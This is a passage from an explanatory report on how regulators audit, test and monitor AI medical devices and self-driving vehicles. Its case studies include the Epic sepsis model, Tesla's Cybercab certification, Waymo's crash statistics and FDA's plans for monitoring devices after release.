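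For an AI company that joins the programme, private auditors therefore do the routine checking in the United States as well as in Europe. This saves everyone effort and may bring more frequent audits than FDA could manage alone, but the participating regulators lose some chances for a second team to notice what the first one missed.

### The scan software in an audit

ISO 13485 dates from 2016 and applies to every kind of device, so it has no clauses on training data. An auditor has to work out questions about AI from the standard's general requirements on design, suppliers and complaints. FDA's guidance on AI devices helps. *AI as health care*, by Scott, Prebula and Kontos, explains that the guidance encourages developers to describe the model openly, test it on representative populations, deal with bias early, and watch for drift, a change in performance after release caused by new data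 or conditions.

Suppose the maker of the scan software trained its model on 40,000 scans from six hospitals. An auditor might ask the following.

| Topic | Question | What records can settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where did the scans come from, and which ones did staff exclude? | Numbers by hospital, scanner and patient age, and the reasons for exclusions | Whether the software works on patients unlike these |
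| Labelling | Who marked the bleeds, and what happened when readers disagreed? | The readers' qualifications, their instructions and their original readings | Whether the agreed diagnosis was right |
| Test-set separation | Did any test patient also appear in the training data? | Overlap between the two lists of patients | Whether engineers tuned the model to the test set without logging it |
| Software versions | Is the version that staff tested the one that hospitals use? | Whether the two files are identical | Whether a hospital's scanner or settings change the results |
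| Complaints | Did every report of a missed bleed get an investigation? | What staff did with each report they received | Misses that nobody noticed or reported |

Overlap between the two patient lists is the easiest of these to check. A model can partly memorise the patients it trained on, so its score rises if some of them are also in the test. The auditor asks for both lists of patient codes and compares them by computer, which takes minutes if the lists are complete and each patient has only one code.

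A leak is harder to find when engineers use the test set to choose among versions of a model. Suppose they tried 30 versions on the same 100 bleeds and released the one with the best score. If all 30 truly detect 90% of bleeds and their errors are independent, there is about an even chance that the best one scored 96% or more by luck. In practice, similar models tend to miss the same bleeds, so the effect would be smaller, but the reported score would still be too high. Every test report would be accurate and no patient would be in both the training and test sets, so an auditor could spot the problem only if the company had kept a log of all 30 runs.

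Outside firms often do the labelling, so the auditor can treat them as suppliers and ask how the maker chose them and checked their work. If two radiologists read each scan and a third settled disagreements, the records should contain all of their readings. A file in which the first two never disagreed would be suspicious, because experts do disagree about faint bleeds. Checking whether the final labels are correct requires reading the scans again, which is a new test rather than an audit of records.

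To check software versions, the auditor can compare digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents. If the fingerprint in the test report matches that of the file on a hospital's computer, the hospital's file is almost certainly identical to the one tested. For each later version, the auditor should find an assessment of whether the change needed a new submission to FDA or fell under a predetermined change control plan, a list of future changes that FDA has already authorised.

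Complaints let the auditor use evidence that the company did not select. An FDA investigator can check the company's files against the agency's own injury reports. Any auditor can search the support desk's raw tickets for missed bleeds that staff closed as user error. But an empty complaints file proves little for this product. A radiologist eventually reads every scan, so when the software misses a bleed, the patient waits longer, and it may be that nobody connects the delay with the software.

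### The EU AI Act's duties for medical AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 would give auditors some of the specific criteria that ISO 13485 lacks. Makers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on the quality of training, validation and test data, and on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Medical AI counts as high-risk if it is a device or a safety component of one, and if device law requires a notified body to assess the product. That covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's analysis, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

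These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, legislators amended the Act to move the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, citing missing standards among other reasons. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI. That standard covers quality management systems for AI providers. A maker that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, so its auditors will have an agreed text for checking company procedures before they have one for data or accuracy.

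Legislators also disagreed about whether the AI Act should apply directly to medical devices. The European Parliament wanted to put the AI requirements into device law, while the Council, which represents the member states, wanted both laws to apply in parallel. The Council prevailed. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) gives the industry's objection that device law is already rigorous and that a second set of duties adds paperwork and delay without making patients safer.

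The industry association's argument is reasonable for risk management and technical documentation, where the two laws require much the same thing. It is weaker for data, because device law has no detailed equivalent of the AI Act's criteria for training sets. Human oversight is another possible gap. Gilbert, a specialist whom Medical Device Network interviewed in early 2026, called the AI Act's requirement on it "completely needed" and did not want the new duties delayed for long. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the amendments, but she thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments only gave legislators more time.

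*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, requires the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already gives equal or better protection. Makers may therefore not know exactly what their auditors will ask for until a year before the deadline.

Notified bodies that already assess medical devices may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI under the AI Act for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. A body that wants to do this work in August 2028 will need a separate designation under the Act by then. To make this easier, the EU allows a single application for both designations where device law provides for one.

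In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would make them the main framework for medical AI and leave the AI Act only a limited role. Notified bodies would check the AI requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment, which is close to what the industry asked for. Until legislators agree on a text, Taylor Wessing advises makers to build the AI Act's duties into their existing ISO 13485 systems rather than run a second system.

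## The case for testing the product itself

Clinical researchers and other advocates of testing accept that a company's records can show what its staff did, but they argue that finding out how the product performs requires measuring it on patients or roads the company did not choose. For example, a tester can run the scan software on another hospital's scans and count the bleeds it misses, without knowing how the company works.

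Testing from outside also suits products whose hazards can't be analysed part by part. For example, testers can send a driving system built as a single AI model through the same junction as any other car.

### How researchers test a diagnostic model

Developers usually train a model on most of their data and test it on the rest, called held-out data. Testing on held-out scans from the same six hospitals can show that the model learned something general rather than memorising its training scans, but not how well it works with another hospital's scanner or patients. Researchers therefore want external validation, a test on patients or sites that played no part in building the model. Testers can use stored scans or run a silent test, in which the software scores current patients but staff do not see the scores.

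Suppose testers collect 5,000 scans, radiologists establish that 100 of them show a bleed, and the scan software produces these results:

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 90 | 490 | 580 |
| Software does not flag it | 10 | 4,410 | 4,420 |
| Total | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that the software flags, here 90 / 100 = 90%. Specificity is the share of scans without a bleed that it does not flag, here 4,410 / 4,900 = 90%. A radiologist receiving the alerts will care more about the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, which is 90 / 580 = 16%. That figure depends on how common bleeds are. In a trauma centre where one scan in ten shows a bleed, half of the same software's alerts would be right.

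Most models produce a score, and somebody must choose the threshold above which the software raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but causes more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen scan with a bleed scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC is convenient for comparing models, but a hospital can't work out from it how many false alarms to expect, and testers can raise it by including many patients who are obviously well.

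Calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match how often the condition occurs. If a model gives 500 patients a 20% risk, about 100 of them should turn out to have the condition. Testers should also report results for subgroups, because an average can hide a serious weakness. The software in the table could have found all 80 bleeds in patients under 75 and only 10 of the 20 in older patients, and its sensitivity would still be 90%. All of these measures need a right answer to compare with, which is harder to define for generative AI that writes free text.

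### What a 510(k) clearance requires

FDA does not require this kind of measurement on patients for every device. To get 510(k) clearance, a new device must be substantially equivalent to an older one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. The new device's technological characteristics may differ if they raise no new questions of safety and effectiveness and data show that it performs as safely and effectively as the predicate, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010).

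FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* calls this standard comparative. Premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices, requires makers to demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on a comparison to another device. FDA adds that safety and effectiveness still underlie every 510(k) decision, and that reviewers look at clinical data "as appropriate". Its draft guidance lists situations in which a maker may need such data, such as when non-clinical tests cannot establish whether the two devices are equivalent.

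The maker of the scan software might therefore submit only accuracy results on stored scans and a comparison with an older bleed detector. The comparison can weaken over time, because a new device can become the predicate for a later one. If reviewers accepted a loss of two percentage points in sensitivity as too small to matter, sensitivity could fall ten points over five generations without any product failing the comparison.

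Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, reports that 96% of more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices came through this route. Kim argues that substantial equivalence does not suit machine learning at all, and proposes regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a new centre for it. The objection is reasonable because two models with the same purpose and design can behave quite differently if they learned from different patients. But Kim goes too far in describing the pathway as designed to eliminate safety and efficacy testing. The FDA reviews performance data, and about half of the authorised AI devices have at least one public clinical study.

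### The evidence behind authorised AI devices

The figure of about half comes from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which covered all 903 AI-enabled devices on FDA's list in August 2024. Hayes (2025) summarises the results in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*. Clinical performance studies were found for 505 devices, or 56%. The makers of almost a quarter of the devices indicated that no such study took place, and the public documents for nearly 20% did not specify whether one had. Only 29% of the 505 studies gave information on men and women separately, and 23% gave it by age group. Most did not publish a sensitivity, specificity or AUC.

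Evidence that patients do better is much scarcer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked at every AI-enabled device FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only 3 of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Another 28 measured accuracy or another stand-in for benefit. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34, and about a quarter enrolled fewer than 100 people.

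The true number of trials is probably higher, because the researchers found them through links on FDA's summary pages, which would not include a trial that a hospital ran after clearance. FDA also holds data that companies have not published, as Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge. Doctors use many ordinary diagnostic tests that have no survival trial behind them, so the figure of 3 in 1,357 reflects a very demanding standard. The missing age and sex results are harder to excuse, since a company that has already run an accuracy study can usually break down the results with little extra work.

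### Do untested devices have more recalls?

If weak testing lets bad products through, devices without clinical studies should have more recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, and 43% of these recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.7. The paper suggests requiring tests on new patients, or issuing clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data.

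*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the link look weaker. It followed the same 903 devices as the study of generalisability and found that 7.8% of those without a clinical study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But recall rates differed even more by type of product, at 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone.

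Ren and colleagues then estimated the risk for a typical radiology device that combines the two and has no reported problems. Its chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost entirely. Some of this narrowing comes from their statistical method, which is designed to pull weak effects towards zero. Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty, year and type of company, but not for hardware, so part of their figure of 2.8 may reflect broken machines rather than untested models.

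Recalls are a poor measure of diagnostic accuracy. Among the recalled devices Ren and colleagues examined, the most commonly reported problem was how people used the product, and a missed bleed that nobody reports will not lead to a recall. A product that outsiders did test provides stronger evidence for outside testing.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that calculates each patient's sepsis risk from the medical record every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had built and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

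In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays there. The model had an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of stays, but about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight people to find one case.

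Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, gives the researchers' explanation for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and left out scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. An auditor relying on the company's records could have confirmed the 405,000 encounters and recalculated the AUC correctly without learning that the model would miss two in three patients with sepsis.

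A later Michigan study also raised the possibility that the model's data encode what clinicians already think, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024). If a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood test and the order raises the patient's score, the model looks accurate in a study but gives the doctor no new information. Results also differed between hospitals. Outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. TechTarget reports that the sepsis model averaged 0.65 in a review of outside validations of Epic's tools.

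In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed several of these criticisms and that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. These results exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. Those patients made up to 30% of the cases at one site.

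In that study, clinicians could see the alerts, which might have prompted them to order the antibiotics and cultures that the researchers used to define sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with a silent test on 198,494 encounters at a Massachusetts hospital group. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used.

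Their breakdown shows that an overall average can hide much weaker results. Under the definition used to train the model, the overall AUC was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The overall figure was higher because it included the many people who went home from the emergency department, hardly any of whom had sepsis. The AUC also fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a blood test for suspected sepsis. On calibration, the predicted and observed risks differed by about 5 percentage points on average, a large error when only 3% of encounters involved sepsis.

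Outside testing can also confirm that a model performs well at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, on 205,005 encounters at emergency departments elsewhere and found AUCs of 0.91 to 0.96. Outside testing of Epic's model showed that the original version performed poorly and, later, that a newer version performed better. But the first large test came three years after release, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025. Wong and colleagues did not study whether either version reduces deaths.

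### Driving tests and China's standard

The simplest driving counterpart is a fixed scenario that anyone can repeat. In the basic-driving protocol from IVASA (2026), a vehicle test scheme, curves have a radius of 250 or 500 metres and the weather must be fair except in specified rain tests. Daytime light must be at least 2,000 lux unless the maker sets a lower limit. If two cars get different results under these conditions, the difference is probably due to the cars. But, as with the EU's staged cut-in, the results apply only to the conditions tested.

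Some people would prefer to test driving systems with something closer to the driving test that people take. That test can be short because the examiner can assume a lot about people. A teenager who stops for one cyclist will recognise another in different clothes, but a trained model might not. A driving system would therefore need a much longer test, with situations that its developers do not know in advance.

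China has gone furthest in writing specific tests into national rules. On 30 July 2026 it published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for automated driving. The standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4, where no one has to take over within the vehicle's operating conditions. It will take effect on 1 July 2027 and does not cover automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

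The Chinese system combines testing with the company audits that UN negotiators favour. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes a review of the maker's safety work, an audit of its safety file, and confirmation tests by a third party in simulation, on a track and on public roads. The benchmark is again a competent and attentive human driver, and some scenarios reflect Chinese traffic. Separate technical standards specify the test methods. The track standard, *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (2022), includes methods for testing at night and in special weather, and rules for selecting tests.

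A draft Chinese road traffic law would require a qualified institution to test whether a self-driving vehicle obeys traffic rules before its maker could get permission to produce or import it. The online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that a draft standard specifying what the test would cover went to public consultation on 3 September, and that the law itself had not passed by late November. An existing recommended standard is broader, covering basic driving, "safe and civilized" driving and emergency avoidance, according to Code of China's *Driving safety test items and methods for intelligent and connected vehicles* (2024).

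These driving tests provide weaker evidence than a good diagnostic study. The 5,000 scans can be a fair sample of the patients a hospital will see, so the software's score on them estimates its future performance. Track scenarios are chosen by people, so a robotaxi that passes 95% of them will not necessarily handle 95% of the situations it encounters on the road. A failure is more informative than a pass, since one collision with a dummy pedestrian in good light shows that something is wrong. Road tests come closer to a fair sample, but dangerous events are so rare that a few weeks of driving may contain none.

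### Independent assurance laboratories

Some American researchers and health systems want independent assurance laboratories to test medical AI. A laboratory would hold scans or records from many hospitals, have its own experts check the diagnoses, and keep the data from developers. Each developer would submit a copy of its software for the laboratory to run, and hospitals could see the sensitivity, false alarms, calibration and subgroup results before buying. The laboratory would use the same patients' scans to test every bleed detector on the market, which no buyer can arrange today.

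Cost is the most common objection. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that young AI companies depend on short funding cycles, that investors reward FDA clearance more than proof of benefit, and that insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not they have been shown to help patients. Another fee would hurt small firms most. Supporters can reply that sharing test data makes testing cheaper. If two radiologists each spent five minutes on every scan, labelling 5,000 scans would take about 830 hours, and one laboratory could then use the labels to test a dozen products. Sharing lowers the cost of testing accuracy, but not of trials of patient outcomes, which need new patients for each product.

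Critics also fear capture, in which laboratories come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. A laboratory that depends on makers' fees may hesitate to fail their products, and a hospital that runs a laboratory may also develop or sell AI. Large companies could help write test criteria that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Supporters answer that companies already sponsor nearly all the registered trials, so independent laboratories are unlikely to make the conflict of interest worse. They can also argue that a published sensitivity is easier to check than an auditor's judgement, because a second laboratory can repeat the test on its own scans. Such checks depend on laboratories publishing their methods and their poor results.

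The objection about unrepresentative data is harder to answer. Large teaching hospitals have the most data, and their patients differ from those of a rural clinic. Existing trials often overlook whole groups. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only 3 of the 34 trials reported results by race or ethnicity, none reported them by language, and almost all excluded children. A laboratory could recruit smaller hospitals and publish the makeup of its patient data, so that a clinic could at least check whether the data include patients like its own.

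Even a broad collection would not show how a product performs in a particular hospital. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had each retrained Epic's sepsis model on their own patients, and to catch 60% of cases they needed alert thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 on the same 100-point scale. A central laboratory could have tested the original model and rejected it if it performed badly, but it would not have tested the retrained versions, so each health system would still have had to check its own.

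## The case for judging systems by their record in use

Some people think regulators should rely mainly on watching products in use, as a hospital does when it checks its own copy of a model. This in-service monitoring means collecting and reporting evidence of how a product performs after release, including on unusual scans and confusing junctions that no tester thought of. Its supporters also object that review before sale can hold back products that are safer than those already in use.

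American vehicle law has followed this approach since 1966, through self-certification. Device companies make a narrower argument, accepting FDA's review before sale but opposing new monitoring rules specific to AI. The trade associations AdvaMed and MDMA told FDA that its quality-system regulation already requires manufacturers to collect feedback, investigate complaints and correct faults, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The Health Innovation Alliance, which represents patient advocates and health care providers among others, largely agreed, though it would accept mandatory studies after sale for high-risk devices.

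### Self-certification and the Tesla Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab is a robotaxi with no fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of them into commercial service in Austin, Texas, and told NHTSA that they met all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the document that opened the investigation, covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and describes an "audit query" into the process and technical data Tesla relied on.

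Tesla may have concluded that a standard written for a driver's brake pedal is not "applicable" to a car without a driver, and NHTSA is examining how far the certification rests on conclusions of that kind. Zoox asked for an exemption for its car and received one in July, but Tesla did not ask for one. Stan (2026) points out in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that self-certification is the normal route. The dispute is about whether a manufacturer can use it for a car that lacks controls the standards specify.

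Tesla and the government ultimately want much the same rules. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) presents the conflict as a dispute over timing, since NHTSA proposed in June to drop the manual brake pedal requirement for driverless vehicles. But the agency insists that the existing standards apply until it finishes rewriting them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

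Tesla answered 21 questions from NHTSA, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its answers contains no information. Outsiders therefore cannot judge Tesla's reasoning as NHTSA's staff can. The federal safety standards also cover equipment, so a Cybercab could meet all of them and still drive through a red light.

### Crash reports, investigations and recalls

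NHTSA relies heavily on its crash-reporting order to find faults in the driving itself. The version in force since June 2025, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), sets the following deadlines for a robotaxi company.

| What happened | When the company must report it |
|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days of learning of the crash |
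| None of these, but damage probably exceeds $1,000 | By the 15th of the following month |
| Less damage, but the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the following month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the robotaxi | No report required |

The order also covers the more serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. A company's reporting deadline starts when it learns of an alleged crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not confirmed the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

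NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. An outside researcher would want all three to work out why a car crashed.

The order improves on what NHTSA had before. Under the older early-warning rules, makers reported quarterly, only when someone alleged a defect, and without identifying vehicles that had automated systems. *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA's case for renewing the order, also explains why the agency extended the deadline for reporting the worst crashes from one day to five. The one-day deadline meant companies had to keep staff on call over weekends, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days.

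The system still depends on companies reporting honestly and on time. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) welcomed the order's survival but said the changes did not meaningfully address underreporting. According to PBS's *NTSB investigating why Tesla is slow in reporting crashes*, federal investigators have examined why Tesla took so long to report some crashes and whether there are other crashes they don't know about. The robotaxi company Cruise gave regulators incomplete accounts of a serious crash in 2023.

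When reports suggest a pattern, NHTSA can open a defect investigation, though this does not itself take a feature off the road. An investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and moves to an engineering analysis if the concern holds up. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance system. The investigation reached the engineering stage about 17 months later, in March 2026, and concerns whether the software recognises that its cameras can't see well enough and warns the driver, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature* (2026). Newsday (2026) reports that NHTSA was examining nine crashes in fog and other poor conditions.

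A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and fix the vehicles free of charge, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. For a driving system, the fix is often a software update, which can reach a whole fleet far sooner than repairs at a garage. But a manufacturer may have to report the defect before it has a fix. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

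### AV STEP and the new federal rules

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed adding independent assessment to this system through a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Participating companies would have let outside assessors examine their safety processes and given NHTSA more data, in return for an easier route to exemptions. The proposal came out days before a change of administration and seems to have gone no further. The new administration announced a framework that April with three principles, which Sedgwick (2025) lists as the safety of vehicles already operating, the removal of unnecessary regulatory barriers, and commercial deployment. As a result, nobody knows whether AV STEP's assessors would have caught faults that do not appear in crash reports.

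In the year to September 2026, NHTSA began work on eight rules, including ones on brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors, mostly to adapt standards that assume a human driver. It also plans to define "behavioral competencies", the things a driving system must be able to do, with tests to measure them. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA will first ask for public comments on this plan and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Until then, federal officials will learn about a robotaxi's driving mostly from what happens on the road.

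### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has the longest driverless record in the United States. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from comparable human drivers over the same distance, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

Counting Waymo's own crashes is fairly simple, but estimating a comparable crash rate for human drivers is harder. In its published method, Waymo divides the number of crashes in police records for the places where it operates by the miles people drive there. It leaves out vehicles unlike its own and roads unlike those its cars use. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because downtown streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

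Waymo then corrects for crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68. Some critics distrust this step because it makes human drivers look worse. If the latest analysis uses the same correction, removing it would lower the 82% to about 74%. That would be too harsh on Waymo, which must report many minor crashes that two human drivers might settle between themselves.

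Outside researchers can check Waymo's crash counts against NHTSA's public reports, although they mostly rely on the company for the mileage. Many accept that its cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the streets where they operate. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, also found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury insurance claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. The gap was 90% when the comparison was limited to recent car models, so newer brakes and airbags explain little of it.

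The disagreement is mainly about how much can be concluded from this record. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that deaths are too rare for a fleet's early mileage to show whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do. The conclusion also depends on the benchmark, and Waymo compares its cars with the average driver rather than the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. A fleet could beat the average by a wide margin and still fall short of the UN standard in some situations.

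Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that ends without a collision, such as passing a stopped school bus, and indirect harm, such as a stalled robotaxi delaying an ambulance. In July, Morrison, NHTSA's head, called on companies to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews.

Other companies' comparisons may deserve less trust. In a letter to NHTSA published in June 2026 and based on a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey called Tesla's safety statistics for Full Self-Driving misleading and incomplete (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He also blamed gaps in NHTSA's data. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every company to report its mileage and use the same benchmark.

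### California's permits and the freeway ban

California can act sooner than NHTSA because a robotaxi company needs the state's permission to operate. Under rules adopted in 2026, a maker must test with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles in each phase for ordinary cars, before it applies to carry the public commercially. It must also prepare a safety case for the vehicle's hardware, software and operations (Awan, 2026, *DMV updates AV rules to improve accountability*). The mileage requirement is low, since a hundred cars driving 100 miles a day would meet it in five days, and 50,000 miles is enough to reveal only frequent faults.

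The rules on conduct are probably more useful. Police can issue the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can close an area electronically, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. It must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. These rules produce evidence about bad driving that didn't lead to a crash, and a company that breaks them can face restrictions on its permit.

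On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, and it then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The ban did not cover city streets, where the cars were still running a week later. Fortune reported that they were giving more than half a million rides a week there.

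Supporters of monitoring can fairly count this as a success, since the state acted on near misses before anyone was hurt. But construction zones had led to a Waymo recall and a freeway suspension earlier in the year. Either the earlier fix did not cover these situations or it did not work, and Waymo's cars returned to freeways before anyone outside the company had established which explanation was correct.

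### What reports of harm miss in hospitals

Medical devices have their own reporting system. A maker must tell FDA when it learns that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. This works reasonably well for a pump that stops or a monitor that fails to transmit, because somebody can see the failure.

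A gradual loss of accuracy is much harder to see. Suppose a hospital takes 5,000 head scans a year, of which 100 show a bleed, and the scan software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% after the hospital replaces its scanners. The software now misses 20 bleeds a year instead of 10, fewer than one extra a month. Each miss shows up only as a longer wait, which doesn't look like a malfunction, so it may go unreported.

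The form is also part of the problem. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* points out that the form has categories only for malfunctions, injury and death. The association suggested adding fields for a model's stability and for differences between its training data and the patients it is now used on. Better fields would help FDA sort the reports, but someone would still have to notice a miss before reporting it.

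The trade groups' argument is weakest here, because complaint handling can't reveal an error that no hospital has detected. Olympus, the endoscope maker, gave a better answer when it told FDA that manufacturers also study device logs already. Manufacturers can see from a log that the software has started to receive different images or raise more alerts. But in this example, the software would raise 570 alerts a year instead of 580, which no one would find unusual. Somebody has to compare the alerts with correct diagnoses to detect the loss.

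### FDA's search for a method and the ECRI contract

On 30 September 2025, FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. In its discussion paper, described in RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* (2025), FDA concluded that tests on stored data do not effectively predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. It asked what to measure, where to get the data, what should trigger a closer look, and how users affect the results. It set no new requirements, according to Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices* (2025).

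In their replies, the trade groups defended the existing rules, while the medical informatics association AMIA asked for continuous monitoring that includes patient outcomes and for hospitals to pool their data (AMIA, *Washington Download*, 2025). Section 522 of the federal device law already lets FDA order a maker to collect data on a device after sale. But according to Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), the agency has said that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to use it much more widely. The paper favours concentrating surveillance on devices whose outputs give objective cause for concern.

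On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. Two weeks earlier its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help it build a method, and had given no timetable or contract value, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) adds that recruitment will run until March 2027 and that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data for public dashboards. If collection starts only after recruitment, the first full results will not appear before 2028.

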